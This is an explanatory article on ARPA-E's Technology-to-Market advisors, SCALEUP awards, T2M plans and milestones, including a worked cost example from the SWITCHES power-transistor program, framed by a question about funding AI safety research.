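# ARPA-E's Tech-to-Market Program and SCALEUP Awards, and Whether They Suit AI Safety Research

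## ARPA-E and the problem of what follows a research award

The Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E) is an agency of the US Department of Energy that pays universities, companies and national laboratories to develop energy technologies too risky for private investors. It does no research itself. It has put more than $4.2 billion into over 1,700 projects since it began work in 2009, according to *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns* (Hiar, 2026). Most of its money goes to awards that last about three years and aim to produce a device that works in a laboratory. An ordinary award does not pay for turning that device into a product.

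ARPA-E has tried to deal with this through staff and money. Its Technology-to-Market program (T2M) assigns commercialization advisors to research teams and requires each team to plan its route to users. Its SCALEUP awards, begun in 2019, fund further work on some of the inventions that succeeded. Publicly funded research on making AI systems safe also has to reach people who did not commission it, chiefly those who build and check AI systems. Whether ARPA-E's staffing model would help there depends partly on how similar the two problems are.

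### Origins and design

The idea came from the National Academies, the private nonprofit institutions that advise the US government on science. In *Rising Above the Gathering Storm*, a 2005 report on American competitiveness, one of their committees recommended an energy agency modeled on the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's funder of speculative research. The agency would have a very small staff who left every three or four years, and the same freedom in hiring and contracting as DARPA. The committee wanted $300 million for the first year and $1 billion a year within five or six years, according to the National Academies' *Overview of ARPA-E*, a chapter of their 2017 assessment of the agency.

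Congress authorized ARPA-E in the America COMPETES Act of 2007 but gave it no money for two years. The DOE Office of Inspector General (2026) reports an opening budget of $15 million from the ordinary 2009 spending act and $400 million from that year's economic stimulus. Annual budgets after that were far below the committee's figure, at $180 million in 2011 and $306 million in 2017.

ARPA-E's independence is protected by law. Under 42 U.S.C. § 16538, the director reports directly to the secretary of energy, the budget is separate from the rest of the department's, and the director may hire up to 120 people outside civil service rules. Earlier offices modeled on DARPA lacked this protection. The Department of Energy ran a small office for novel energy research from 1977 to 2000, inside its normal hierarchy and on $10–11 million a year in the mid-1990s, and it never produced the large advances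 it was meant to. The Department of Homeland Security set up its own version of DARPA in 2002, then kept it to conventional projects of moderate risk. Both offices were also short of money, so their failures do not show that independence alone makes the difference.

The same statute confines ARPA-E to work that industry is unlikely to undertake by itself because of technical and financial uncertainty. As far as practicable, the agency must not fund a project unless the applicant has made a sufficient attempt to find private financing or indicates that the project is not commercially viable on its own. The rule keeps public money from going to projects that investors would have funded anyway, but it also means that ARPA-E's projects start out, more or less by definition, as ones that investors do not want.

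### Program directors

ARPA-E is small, with 63 full-time posts in its 2026 budget. Its central figures are its program directors, who are scientists and engineers serving renewable terms of up to three years. A "program" here means a set of projects that share one technical theme and run for a fixed period. The statute makes the program director responsible for setting the program's goals, inviting applications, choosing projects on merit, monitoring them, looking for commercial uses and recommending that the agency restructure or end projects that fall short.

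At the time of the 2017 assessment, nearly every new program began as a pitch in a job interview. Once hired, the program director spent months reading the literature, visiting laboratories and companies, and looking for "white space", a technical area that neither private investors nor other federal programs covered. One early program director spent six months researching power grids. A workshop with outside experts followed, and then a debate in which the other program directors challenged the proposal. If the agency's director approved the resulting proposal, ARPA-E published a call for applications.

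Outside experts score those applications, but the scores do not bind the agency. Franklin Orr, then the Energy Department's under secretary for science and energy, defended this by saying that normal peer review "kills many promising ideas". As a result, a great deal depends on who the program directors are. A second National Academies review, published in August 2026, found that hiring had shifted toward late-career people and those from national laboratories. Lowry (2026), in *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation*, adds that a large majority of program directors had never worked in a startup. Such directors may judge the science well but know little about selling a product.

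### An ordinary award

Competition for ARPA-E awards is heavy. The agency's first call, in 2009, drew 3,700 short concept papers. It encouraged 334 full applications and chose 37 of them. Applicants see the reviewers' comments and can reply before the decision, which DARPA does not allow.

In 2017 the agency made two kinds of award. Proof-of-concept awards were under $1 million, ran for 6 to 18 months and tested whether an idea worked. Technology development awards were between $2 million and $10 million, typically ran for 36 months and were meant to turn an idea into a laboratory-scale prototype. The average across both was $2.7 million. The agency's cumulative totals as of 2026 work out to about $2.5 million per project, so the average has hardly changed. Recipients must also pay part of the project's cost themselves. This cost share is normally at least 20 percent, with lower minimums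 for small businesses, nonprofits and universities.

Most ARPA-E awards are cooperative agreements, which presume substantial involvement by the agency. Scientists with a research grant are usually left alone between reports, but under these agreements ARPA-E's staff can intervene at any time, change the technical direction or stop the work.

ARPA-E bases its use of that power on milestones, which are agreed, measurable results with dates attached. The agency and the team draw up the list by working backward from the final deliverable. Teams tend to offer targets they know they can hit, while the agency pushes for ones "to the edge, but not over". In a solar program from 2014, for example, some teams had to aim from the start for modules that converted more than 30 percent of the sunlight falling on them, stood less than 2.5 centimeters high and would cost under $125 per square meter to produce.

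A few of the milestones are go/no-go points, which typically begin early in the second year. At each one, ARPA-E may continue the project, redirect it, put it on hold until more data arrive, or terminate it. In practice it has adjusted projects more often than it has ended them. By May 2015 it had funded roughly 400 projects and ended 21 of them early for missed milestones. That is a low share for an agency whose founders expected quick terminations, though many of the 400 were still running.

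ARPA-E also sets aside a project's full funding at the start, so a team that meets its milestones doesn't have to worry about a budget cut halfway through. This protection has mattered, given the agency's history in Washington.

### The budget and the attempts to close the agency

ARPA-E had $460 million in fiscal year 2025 and $350 million in 2026, according to the *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, which defends the Department of Energy's budget request to Congress. For 2027 the White House has asked for $200.3 million, 43 percent less than in 2026.

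President Trump's first administration had wanted to go further. According to Inside Climate News, its 2017 budget proposal would have cut ARPA-E by 93 percent, effectively closing it. The administration argued that the private sector was "better positioned" to advance and commercialize disruptive energy technology. A Senate subcommittee rejected the plan, according to *ARPA-E* (2017), a study by ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank. The administration also tried to withhold money that Congress had already appropriated, the environmental news outlet Grist reported. It proposed eliminating the agency again for fiscal 2021, and House Appropriations Committee Democrats responded with a bill that included $435 million for ARPA-E.

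In Trump's second term, the White House has proposed shrinking ARPA-E rather than eliminating it. The Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Congressional Justification* requested $200 million, 57 percent less than the year before, and called this a "fiscally responsible level". Congress provided $350 million in an act the president signed on January 23, 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026). For 2027, the House bill would provide $300 million, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) did not release the text of its energy bill until November 12, six weeks into the fiscal year, so the full-year figure was still undecided then.

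Current projects already have their funding, so a budget cut reduces the number of new ones. The 2027 request would keep the $40 million for staff and overheads and reduce project funds from $310 million to $160.3 million. At $2.5 million each, the smaller amount would fund about 64 new projects instead of 124. This is only a rough estimate, since award sizes vary widely.

The obvious reply to the 2017 argument for closing ARPA-E is that, by law, the agency should fund only what private investors have passed over. The argument is harder to dismiss for the period after an award, because ARPA-E itself relies on others, including private investors, to take over then.

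### What the award leaves unpaid

Engineers rate how finished a technology is on the nine-level technology readiness level (TRL) scale, which NASA devised and the Department of Energy also uses. At level 1, someone has observed a basic principle. At level 3, an experiment has shown that the idea can work. At level 4, the main parts work together in a laboratory, and at level 9, the complete system runs in ordinary service. ARPA-E's technology development awards aim for roughly the middle of the scale.

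At that point the project has a prototype, a working version built to show that the technology performs to specification. Skilled people may have made it by hand, at a cost no customer would pay. The next step is usually a pilot, a small-scale run of the real process under realistic conditions, such as a short production line or a small plant feeding actual equipment. Unlike a prototype, a pilot can show things such as how many units come out defective, how long they last and what each would cost in volume. It also costs far more, and has to be paid for with follow-on funding, which is money from other sources that continues a project after its ARPA-E award ends.

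Investors hesitate at this stage because the prototype has settled the scientific question but left most of theirs open. Answering those questions is expensive, and any profit may be many years off. Grist calls this stage by its common name, the "valley of death" between experiment and big business. The Energy Department explains in its budget papers that it created SCALEUP because some technologies needed further proof "at a scale pertinent to investment" even after a successful award.

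Many of the department's other offices, unlike ARPA-E, work from long-term technology roadmaps and may support the same line of research through several stages. ARPA-E may extend an award while a team looks for money, but the National Academies wrote in 2017 that other funders must eventually step in. ARPA-E's staffing rules add to the difficulty. A program director who spends the first months of a three-year term designing a program, and then launches three-year projects, will leave before those projects finish unless the agency renews the term. The team then loses its best-informed supporter when it is starting to look for new ones.

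Some companies do survive the period after a research award. Fervo Energy, which draws electricity from very deep geothermal wells, had ARPA-E support as early as 2019 and went public in 2026. Natron Energy, which developed sodium-ion batteries with ARPA-E's help, did not survive. In 2024 it announced a $1.4 billion factory in North Carolina, several hundred times the size of an average award. Grist reports that private interest in electric vehicles then cooled after the presidential election, and the company could not find investors for the plant. Its obstacle by then was weak demand, which laboratory milestones do not measure, and it shut down in 2025.

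### The missing buyer

DARPA's projects also end at an early stage, but they usually have a likely buyer. DARPA is part of the Defense Department, and the armed services are the natural customer for a better sensor or a quieter aircraft. They have a procurement budget, can say in advance what they need, and will often pay a high price for performance that nobody else offers. They may still decline to buy, but a DARPA team at least knows which customer it has to persuade.

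An ARPA-E team generally can't count on its own department as a customer, because the Energy Department is not the main buyer of batteries, transformers or heat pumps. The buyers are utilities, carmakers, builders and factory owners, each with different requirements, and most already have a product that does the job. Electricity from a new source is worth the same to a household as electricity from an old one, so a newcomer often has to compete on cost against rivals that have been getting cheaper for decades. Some technologies are even harder to sell. Chris Bataille, an energy researcher at Columbia University, told Grist that the projects at issue would probably be profitable but "they're just not valued unless the government values them". For example, customers who pay nothing for pollution have little reason to pay extra for low-carbon steel.

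Congress made some allowance for this by requiring the director to look for chances to work with federal agencies' purchasing programs. It also requires at least 5 percent of the agency's appropriation to go to technology transfer and outreach, or $17.5 million at the 2026 budget. Federal purchasing can give some products a first customer, but developers of most energy hardware have to find buyers in private markets.

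The 2017 assessment traces the T2M program directly to this difference. ARPA-E copied much of DARPA's structure, but its recipients, unlike DARPA's, do not sell mainly into a single procurement system, so the agency built an in-house commercialization staff. At the time of the assessment, it had 13 T2M advisors, nearly as many as its 16 program directors.

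## What a technology-to-market advisor does

A T2M advisor is an ARPA-E employee who helps research teams work out who would buy their technology, what it would have to cost, and who might pay for the work once the award ends. Each project has an advisor, but the program director runs it.

ARPA-E staff describe the job in much the same way. *ARPA-E Technology-to-Market Overview* (Radhakrishnan and Ridley, 2023), a set of slides for funded teams, divides it into four parts: coaching teams and setting milestones, techno-economic analysis, market studies, and building relationships. ARPA-E's recruitment notice for the post, *Technology-to-Market Advisor*, gives more detail.

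### The four parts of the job

The advisor coaches the team on business planning, intellectual property, product development and supply chains. The advisor's main contact is the "T2M lead", a project member with training or experience in entrepreneurship, business or technology licensing. The lead has to know the technology well, attend every project review and make sure the team carries out its T2M plan. Radhakrishnan and Ridley urge teams to approach potential customers immediately, to learn about their problems before trying to sell them anything.

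Techno-economic analysis is a calculation of what a technology would cost at production scale and which technical results drive that cost. In an invented example, a university team has a new membrane that separates gases for factories. Made in volume, the membrane would cost $300 per square meter and last three years, or $100 per square meter per year. The membrane that factories use now does the same work, costs $100 per square meter and lasts two years, or $50 per year. The team had planned to spend its award raising gas flow through each square meter by 10 percent. A factory would then need about 9 percent less membrane, which would cut the yearly cost to the equivalent of $91. Doubling the membrane's life to six years would cut it to $50. On these numbers the team should work on durability first, which it might not have guessed from the science alone.

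Market studies cover who the customers are, what they use now and which regulations apply. Radhakrishnan and Ridley describe a loop in which facts about competitors, manufacturing and unit cost shape the hardware specifications, and new technical results then change the assessment of the market. The studies also cover the order in which a technology might enter different markets. By Radhakrishnan and Ridley's account, lithium-ion batteries first served customers who wanted long life and high energy density, then customers who also needed to recharge them, and finally customers who needed all of that at low cost.

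To build relationships, advisors keep up contacts among companies, investors and government offices, and introduce teams to the right ones. *ARPA-E's Internal Operations*, another chapter of the National Academies' 2017 assessment, reports that advisors found most of their funding leads through their own networking. Coordination with the rest of the Energy Department was informal. The help a team gets therefore depends a good deal on whom its advisor knows.

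### One project from start to finish

ARPA-E's advisors can start work before a project exists, running techno-economic analyses while a program director is still designing the program. A program-wide cost target, such as the $125 per square meter in the 2014 solar program, needs this type of analysis. Outside reviewers later consider whether each applicant has a reasonable strategy for getting from the laboratory to commercial use, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017).

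After ARPA-E selects a team, the two sides negotiate the award, which usually takes about 90 days. The program director negotiates the technical milestones, and the advisor and the team write market milestones to go with them. For the membrane team, these might be to interview ten factory operators by month six and get one of them to agree to test a sample by month eighteen. The team must also work closely with the advisor to finish its T2M plan before it receives any money.

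Radhakrishnan and Ridley call the first six months critical for commercialization. The Department of Energy puts the emphasis later, describing in its budget papers how advisors and program directors work closely with teams "as project teams demonstrate success". Both can be true, but the timing is difficult. The National Academies committee warned that milestones for attracting investors could burden an early-stage project that has not yet shown its technology works. A team still struggling to make its first membrane has little to show an investor, though it can already learn a lot from a factory operator.

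During the award, the team reports to ARPA-E every quarter and meets with its program director, who rates the project green, yellow or red on technical progress, cost, schedule and overall performance. In 2015, ARPA-E added a rating for technology-to-market performance. Among the completed projects the committee studied, 55 percent of quarterly overall ratings were green, 38 percent yellow and 7 percent red. A red rating means that the team missed a go/no-go milestone and might not recover.

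Market findings can also change the research at these reviews. At least 45 percent of the projects had a milestone added or deleted, and the share with any change to their milestones is probably higher, because the agency's database did not record changes to the wording or date of an existing milestone. If the membrane team's interviews showed that factories cared mostly about how long a membrane lasts, the advisor could recommend a new durability target to the program director, who could then agree on one with the team.

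Advisors and program directors also visit teams, often together. ARPA-E tells candidates for the advisor's job that travel could take up more than half their time, and says that advisors have historically spent two weeks of each month in Washington and two on the road. Its policy is that program directors should normally visit each project at least twice a year. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Additional Action Would Assist the Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2026) examined 20 awards and found seven that had received no visit and two for which ARPA-E had no record of the visits it said it had made. ARPA-E blamed pandemic travel restrictions and the 2019 government shutdown for some of the gaps, and said it had treated software and purely computational projects as a low priority for visits. The auditors chose the awards by judgment, so the results do not apply to all of ARPA-E's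 projects. The audit covered program directors' oversight and did not separately check how often advisors visited.

As the award nears its end, the advisor's main task is to find someone to fund the next stage. ARPA-E's *The Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy Overview* (2024) describes the aim as positioning successful projects so that partners are likely to commit after the agency's funding ends. One tool is ARPA-E's annual summit, which drew about 2,000 people in the mid-2010s. Every team with a current award had to attend and got a booth, and the agency invited venture firms, banks, established companies and other government funders. Some teams may also apply for a SCALEUP award.

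ARPA-E has much less contact with a team after its award closes. Its officials told the auditors that they track former projects by following their later funding and watching the news. Most manufacturing begins after the award closes, sometimes several years later, and by then the advisor may have left the agency.

### What an advisor can and cannot decide

The advisor has influence over a project but few formal powers. The U.S. Code makes the program director responsible even for the search for commercial uses. Only the agency's director can make the final funding decision. An advisor on an ordinary award can suggest that a team change course, but can't order it to, alter its budget, or stop its work.

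Even so, the advisor can affect a project. *HITEMMP Annual Technical Review* (Kizilyalli, 2022), a presentation to teams in one ARPA-E program, describes the program director, the T2M advisor and the technical contractors as "very active advisors" on each project. The advisor also helps write the market milestones that become part of the award. The Energy Department says in its budget papers that projects face strict commercialization milestones as well as technical ones, so that ARPA-E can quickly shift money to the most promising technologies. Missing a market milestone can therefore count against a team, although the program director decides how much it matters.

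ARPA-E hires its technical contractors, called SETAs (short for systems engineering and technical assistance), through companies such as Booz Allen Hamilton. They give the program director deeper technical knowledge and help keep a project steady when program directors change, which happened at least once in 70 percent of the projects in the 2017 analysis. Contractors can take an active part in a project, but federal rules bar them from representing the government, while an advisor's job includes representing ARPA-E to investors, companies and other agencies. ARPA-E relies heavily on contractors, and its 2026 budget has $17.1 million for technical and management support from outside firms, compared with $14.1 million for the salaries and benefits of its own staff.

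Advisors have more authority on SCALEUP awards. According to ARPA-E's recruitment notice for the post, *Technology-to-Market Advisor, Seeding Critical Advances for Leading Energy technologies with Untapped Potential*, the advisor evaluates applicants, recommends which to select, and leads a team of technical and commercial specialists. The advisor also negotiates agreements, including milestones, intellectual property terms and budgets. On an ordinary award, most of those tasks belong to the program director. The difference makes sense because a technology's main scientific question should be answered by the time it reaches SCALEUP, and the remaining risks are mostly about manufacturing, customers and money.

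Advisors report to ARPA-E's deputy director for commercial development, not to the program directors they work with. This gives them some independence, but the National Academies committee saw a risk that the two groups would become isolated from each other.

### Numbers, backgrounds and pay

The 13 advisors in the 2017 assessment made up about a quarter of ARPA-E's staff, not counting contractors. ARPA-E had started 471 projects by the end of 2015 and finished 234 of them, which left about 237 still running, or about 18 per advisor. Over about 220 working days a year, an advisor who spent no time on program design, workshops or looking for investors could have given each project about 12 days. An advisor with that workload can guide a team's commercial work, but can't do it for them.

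The current number of advisors is harder to establish because the budget papers do not count them separately. The Department of Energy reports that staffing for the whole agency fell from 71 full-time posts in 2024 to 67 in 2025 and 63 in 2026. If advisors still make up the same share of staff as in 2017, there are about 15 of them, but this is a rough guess. At least three were serving in September 2025, when they spoke to the committee preparing the National Academies' *Evaluation of ARPA-E's Mission and Goals* (2025).

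Most advisors in 2017 had started with a science or engineering degree and later added an MBA or business experience. ARPA-E now asks for 5 to 30 years of experience, a technical degree and a graduate degree, and prefers people who have already managed the commercialization of a technology. For the SCALEUP post, it wants at least 15 years of experience, including projects with budgets above $10 million. ARPA-E's *Program Director* job notice requires a doctorate and at least 10 years in research and development.

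Advisors usually specialize. In 2020, for example, Madhav Acharya's work at ARPA-E covered liquid fuels made with renewable energy, low-carbon cement, and turning methane into hydrogen and carbon. An earlier edition of ARPA-E's job posting *Technology-to-Market Advisor* was for a specialist in marine technologies, ideally someone who knew fields such as sea farming, deep-water energy and shipping. Specializing helps because an advisor who knows which cement companies test new products is of limited use to a team building ship engines. It also means ARPA-E needs different advisors as its programs change.

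Advisors serve full time for at least three years and can stay longer if they and the agency agree. Program directors typically stay for three to five years. ARPA-E may use private recruiting firms to find them. The law lets the agency hire up to 120 people outside civil service rules, but its budget includes only 63 posts, so money limits hiring more than the law does.

An advisor's basic salary can't exceed Level II of the Executive Schedule, the federal pay scale for senior officials. That level is $228,000 in the Office of Personnel Management's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* (2026). The U.S. Code allows extra payments of up to $25,000 a year, with lower limits in some cases, so an advisor could earn at most $253,000 in 2026. That is high for a government job, but someone who has already taken an energy product to market could probably earn more in industry. Advisors also have to disclose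 their finances and pass a background check.

### Similar jobs elsewhere

A university's technology-transfer office collects reports of new inventions from researchers, files patents and negotiates licenses with companies. Since the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, universities have generally been able to own inventions from federally funded research. The transfer office usually gets involved once there is something to patent, whereas an ARPA-E advisor works for the funder, starts before the research does and owns no inventions to license.

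The advisor and the transfer office can work well together. An advisor might find a manufacturer interested in the membrane, and the transfer office would then write the license. The office also stays involved for longer, because a university that keeps ownership of a subject invention (one it conceived or first made to work under a federal award) must report to the government on the invention's use every year for at least 10 years after disclosing it.

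Outside mentors give advice similar to an ARPA-E advisor's. The National Science Foundation's Innovation Corps, or I-Corps, trains academic teams to find out whether anyone wants what they have invented. In its national course, which lasts about seven weeks, each team is expected to interview around 100 potential customers with help from an industry mentor. An ARPA-E advisor may have a team do similar interviews, but stays with the project for years and can bring the team's findings to the people who control the project's milestones and funding.

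This access helps a team but can also make it more guarded. An I-Corps mentor has no say over a grant, so a researcher loses little by admitting that customers were not interested. Radhakrishnan and Ridley describe ARPA-E as a partner and ask teams to contact the agency as soon as they see a problem. A team may still hesitate because the advisor's colleague will rate the project at the end of the quarter.

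A venture investor on a company's board has more power than either of them. Investors own shares, so they gain if the company succeeds, and a board seat gives them a vote on matters such as the budget, the chief executive and whether to sell the company. They can also invest more of their fund's money. An ARPA-E advisor has no shares and no vote, and can only introduce a team to people who have money. But the advisor can work with teams that no investor would back yet, including those that may never form a company. An investor has a duty to the fund's backers, so would find it hard to spend three years on a university laboratory with no plan to sell anything.

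### Reluctant teams and conflicting advice

Suppose the professor who developed the membrane wants to publish results and train students, but not start a company. ARPA-E allows for this. The team's T2M lead may have a background in licensing, and the agency lists licensing, joint ventures and joint development with other companies among the routes its SCALEUP advisors should consider. The advisor would then look for manufacturers that might license the membrane and find out what test results they would need to see. A student or postdoctoral researcher from the lab might also start a company without the professor.

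The advisor's job is much harder if nobody on the team wants to spend time on commercialization. The team needs a T2M plan to receive its money, but it could write one and then do little about it. The advisor can run the cost analysis and make the introductions, and the program director can mark the project down for missing its market milestones, but neither can make a researcher care about customers. If the membrane still met its technical targets, ARPA-E would have a working technology with nobody to bring it to market.

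Conflicts inside the agency are harder to resolve. Radhakrishnan and Ridley use algae as an example of how technologies enter markets. They list nutritional supplements and pharmaceuticals as the first market and "commodity fuels," followed by a question mark, as the eventual one. An advisor might tell an algae team to concentrate on supplements, which sell for far more per kilogram than fuel, while the program director might want cheap fuel because ARPA-E's legal purpose is to develop energy technologies. The best strain for a supplement may be a poor one for fuel, and the team has about three years and one budget, so it may not be able to pursue both.

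The program director has more authority here than the advisor because the director negotiates the technical milestones, rates the project and recommends whether it should continue. Kizilyalli, then a program director and ARPA-E's associate director for technology, told teams that active management is "all about meeting the goals of the Program". The advisor can argue openly, which ARPA-E encourages among its staff, but can't overrule the decision.

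There is a good case for this arrangement, because customers tend to ask for better versions of what they already buy, while ARPA-E exists to fund things that industry is not asking for. An advisor who followed today's demand too closely could turn an energy program into a source of modest products in other fields. If the disagreement is only about which market should come first, the team could keep fuel as its research target and sell supplements after the award to stay in business. But if the advisor's analysis shows that algae fuel would be too expensive even with every technical milestone met, the program director's own goal is out of reach, and the sensible response is to change the target or end the project. Whether that happens depends on how seriously the program director takes the analysis.

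### Program directors without startup experience

This is why program directors' backgrounds matter to advisors. ARPA-E's initial staff had experience with energy startups and venture capital. Of the 32 program directors that the National Academies studied for the 2017 assessment, 34 percent had worked only in industry since their last degree, 28 percent only in academia, and 38 percent in both. Lowry reports that the August 2026 review found that hiring had moved away from people with industry-only careers and that most program directors had no startup experience.

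Experience outside startups also helps. Someone who has spent 20 years at a turbine manufacturer may know more about what utilities will buy than the founder of a small software company. But someone who has never worked at a startup or university spinoff may underestimate the particular problems these companies face, such as running out of cash before the first order arrives.

With this shift, more of ARPA-E's commercial judgment has to come from its advisors, who have less authority than program directors and many projects each. Their advice is also harder to get across, since a program director who has never had to raise money may see a market milestone as a distraction from the science. The 2026 committee recommended that ARPA-E actively recruit program directors with a wider range of expertise and from different career stages. Hiring advisors with startup experience would also help, but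 ARPA-E's advisor notices list it only as "a plus". A small company with an ARPA-E award could therefore have a program director and an advisor who have never worked at a small company.

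## What the technology-to-market plan requires

In the T2M plan, a research team explains how its technology will reach users. The plan covers who would buy the technology, who would make it, which rules apply to it, who owns the inventions and who might pay for the next stage. The team keeps revising the plan during the award.

Under the U.S. Code, ARPA-E treats T2M plans, market studies and cost models as private business information, so the public can't get them through freedom of information requests. Teams can therefore be frank about the weak points in their business, but outsiders can't compare old plans with what happened later. The agency's calls for applications are public, though. For example, *Unlocking Lasting Transformative Resiliency Advances by Faster Actuation of Power Semiconductor Technologies* (2023) invited small businesses to develop faster semiconductor switches for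 the electricity grid, with planned awards of about $296,000 to $4.2 million.

### What the plan covers

The T2M lead, the advisor's main contact on the team, is responsible for finishing the plan. Radhakrishnan and Ridley specify one person for the job, which makes sense because a shared task may not get done on a team of scientists and students.

The team then has to identify its markets. For the grid switches, the eventual customers were electric utilities, which were investing more than $70 billion a year in transmission and distribution. Utilities are slow to buy new equipment, so ARPA-E suggested that teams also look at factories, aerospace, vehicles and communications equipment, where a new device might sell sooner. A company that sold to carmakers first could build up its suppliers and service staff, then show utilities a record of how the device performs in use.

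Applicants need to understand their customers as well as their market. A utility, for example, buys large pieces of equipment that each contain many transistors, rather than individual transistors. ARPA-E therefore told applicants to estimate the benefit to the whole system. It also urged them to talk to utilities, equipment suppliers and system integrators (companies that combine components into working equipment).

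The main competitor was silicon, the material in nearly all existing power electronics. Devices made from newer semiconductors perform better but had been slow to spread on the grid. ARPA-E attributed this mostly to their cost, a shortage of reliability data, and a lack of manufacturers and suppliers. An applicant who compared only performance would have missed most of the reasons customers stayed with silicon.

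Utilities go through a complex regulatory approval process for large investments and want extensive demonstrations and pilots of anything new. A plan that leaves out these steps could put the first sale years too early.

For manufacturing, ARPA-E expected a cost assessment covering materials, equipment and the production process. It encouraged teams to work with existing power electronics manufacturers, which could help with the supply chain and later with sales and repairs. Teams also had to agree to manufacture any product based on a subject invention substantially in the United States, unless they could convince the Energy Department that this was not commercially feasible. The condition also applies to companies that license the invention. A team hoping to use a contract manufacturer in Asia would need a waiver, and should know this before estimating its costs. In at least one other program,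 teams had to submit a US manufacturing plan with their application, according to slides from ARPA-E (2022).

Intellectual property is mostly a question of who owns what. Suppose a university invents a new switch and a partner company designs its packaging. A manufacturer would want to know whom to pay for a license, and whether either partner could block the deal. Teams with more than one member therefore need a written agreement on how to manage their intellectual property. ARPA-E reimburses up to $30,000 of patent costs on an award's inventions, and a team can ask the agency to waive the limit.

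Finally, the team has to look for partners and money. The law requires program directors, when choosing projects, to weigh whether applicants have considered commercial uses, including the feasibility of working with a company. In an undated presentation, ARPA-E asked, "What happens to this project when the funding runs out?" The slides show a 36-month award and stress month 37, when a team needs money from industry or another government program.

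### When each part is due

The table gives the main deadlines under the 2023 call. The last row comes from the federal rules on inventions.

| What the team provides | When it is due |
|---|---|
| Intended products, uses and a cost assessment | With the full application |
| First T2M plan | During award negotiations, with the program director's approval before the agency signs |
| Intellectual property and data management plans | Within six weeks of the start of the award |
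| Updates to the T2M plan and reports on market work | Regularly during the award |
| Reports on how the owner is using each invention | Every year for at least 10 years after disclosure |

ARPA-E expected to announce the winning teams in August 2023 and sign agreements in December, which would give them about four months to settle their first plans. The agency can waive or change the plan requirement, and it exempted businesses that received only a Phase I award, from the first and smallest stage of federal small-business funding.

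According to ARPA-E's project management slides (2023), every award also needs a data management plan, even if only one organization is involved. This plan and the intellectual property plan both have a six-week deadline, which is tight for partners who haven't yet discussed ownership, especially if one of them is a university with its own lawyers.

### The SWITCHES cost target

For most of these elements, the team collects and records facts about the market. Those facts are more useful if they change the research, as in ARPA-E's SWITCHES program. Its projects began in 2014 and worked on power transistors, the electronic switches that control large currents in electric cars, factory motors and solar equipment. The program concentrated on silicon carbide, gallium nitride and diamond, which can waste less energy than silicon and work at higher voltages and temperatures.

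ARPA-E had already funded better devices made from the first two materials. *Wide Band-Gap Semiconductor Based Power Electronics for Energy Efficiency* (Kizilyalli, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) explains that cost still kept them out of price-sensitive markets such as cars, trains and industrial motors. The agency therefore looked at what buyers were paying for silicon switches. Those for currents below 50 amperes cost as little as 5 cents per ampere, but high-current ones cost more. ARPA-E set a target of 10 cents per ampere for a packaged device rated for 100 amperes and 1,200 volts. At that price, the new devices could compete with the best silicon ones of the same class.

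The target is $10 per device, because 100 amperes at 10 cents per ampere is $10. The National Academies' case study of SWITCHES gives the target as "below" 10 cents, so $10 is the upper limit. Researchers could now judge a laboratory result by what the device would cost to produce. For example, a gallium nitride transistor that set an efficiency record but would cost $40 to produce in volume would miss the target.

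The target also affected how teams designed their devices. Manufacturers had been making silicon carbide transistors in small numbers, in special facilities with unusual process steps. Monolith Semiconductor instead designed devices that an existing silicon factory could make on its ordinary production line, which spread the factory's overheads over far more products. Further changes to the design and process raised the share of working devices to a commercially acceptable level. By 2018 the company expected to reach 10 cents per ampere soon.

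### A worked example

*Techno-Economic Analysis at ARPA-E* (Monteiro, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes three levels of techno-economic analysis. For its proposal, a team roughly estimates production cost, compares it with existing products and works out the minimum performance the technology needs to be economic. During the project, the team replaces its assumptions with results and adds revenue estimates. The third and most detailed level is for deciding whether to make a large investment.

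The first level can be very simple. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose it costs $3,000 to make a wafer, the thin disc of semiconductor on which manufacturers build devices, and that each wafer holds 400 devices of 100 amperes. Some of them will be faulty, and the share that works is called the yield. Leaving out packaging, the calculation is:

cost per working device = wafer cost ÷ (devices per wafer × yield)

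At a yield of 75 percent, 300 devices work and each costs $10, which just meets the target. At 50 percent, only 200 work and each costs $15, or 15 cents per ampere, which misses it.

A team stuck at 50 percent could still reach $10 by cutting the cost of a wafer to $2,000, or by making the devices a third smaller so that 600 fit on each wafer. Each smaller device would still have to carry 100 amperes, so the current through each square millimeter would rise by half. The team can therefore meet the price target by solving either a manufacturing problem or a physics problem, whichever it has a better chance with.

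The calculation also shows which unknowns matter most. Monteiro and colleagues advise teams to estimate upper and lower bounds for any uncertain number. If a wafer could cost anywhere from $2,700 to $3,300, a device would cost between $9 and $11 at a 75 percent yield. If the wafer costs $3,000 but the yield could be anywhere from 50 to 80 percent, a device would cost between $9.38 and $15. The team should therefore work on yield before spending weeks asking suppliers for exact wafer prices. Asking may not work anyway, since manufacturers rarely reply to people who don't look like serious customers.

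Packaging makes the target harder to meet. If it adds $1 to each device, the wafer can account for only $9, and the yield has to be about 83 percent. The company also needs to make a profit, so it can't keep selling a device for $10 if it costs $10 to make.

SWITCHES had mixed results. Kizilyalli and colleagues report that its projects reached an 80 percent yield for gallium nitride diodes of 100 amperes and 1,200 volts, and they estimate that such devices should be able to reach 5 to 7 cents per ampere, or $5 to $7 each. Unlike diodes, transistors can switch current on and off, but they were harder to make because the teams could not add impurities to selected areas of gallium nitride cleanly enough. With the program nearly over, no project had met all its targets for voltage, current and cost. By then ARPA-E had started another program, PNDIODES, which funded seven projects to solve the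 impurity problem.

Even a team that met every target would have needed someone to manufacture its device. The National Academies committee noticed that most of the large power electronics companies were missing from SWITCHES, and saw this as a lack of "catchers" to take over a successful technology. It estimated that a promising device would need another two to five years of funding after a three-year project. Most of the participating companies were too small to pay for this themselves, and the committee suggested that the program's commercial strategy might need refining.

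### Milestones and what happens when a team misses one

Milestones make a cost target part of the award. In the invented example, the team and ARPA-E might agree on a yield of 60 percent by month 18 and 75 percent by month 30. Other elements of the plan can also become milestones, but they have to be as easy to check as a yield. "Explore the car market" is a bad milestone because nobody could say when the team had finished. A better one would be to get written requirements for price, voltage and lifetime from three makers of car chargers by month 12.

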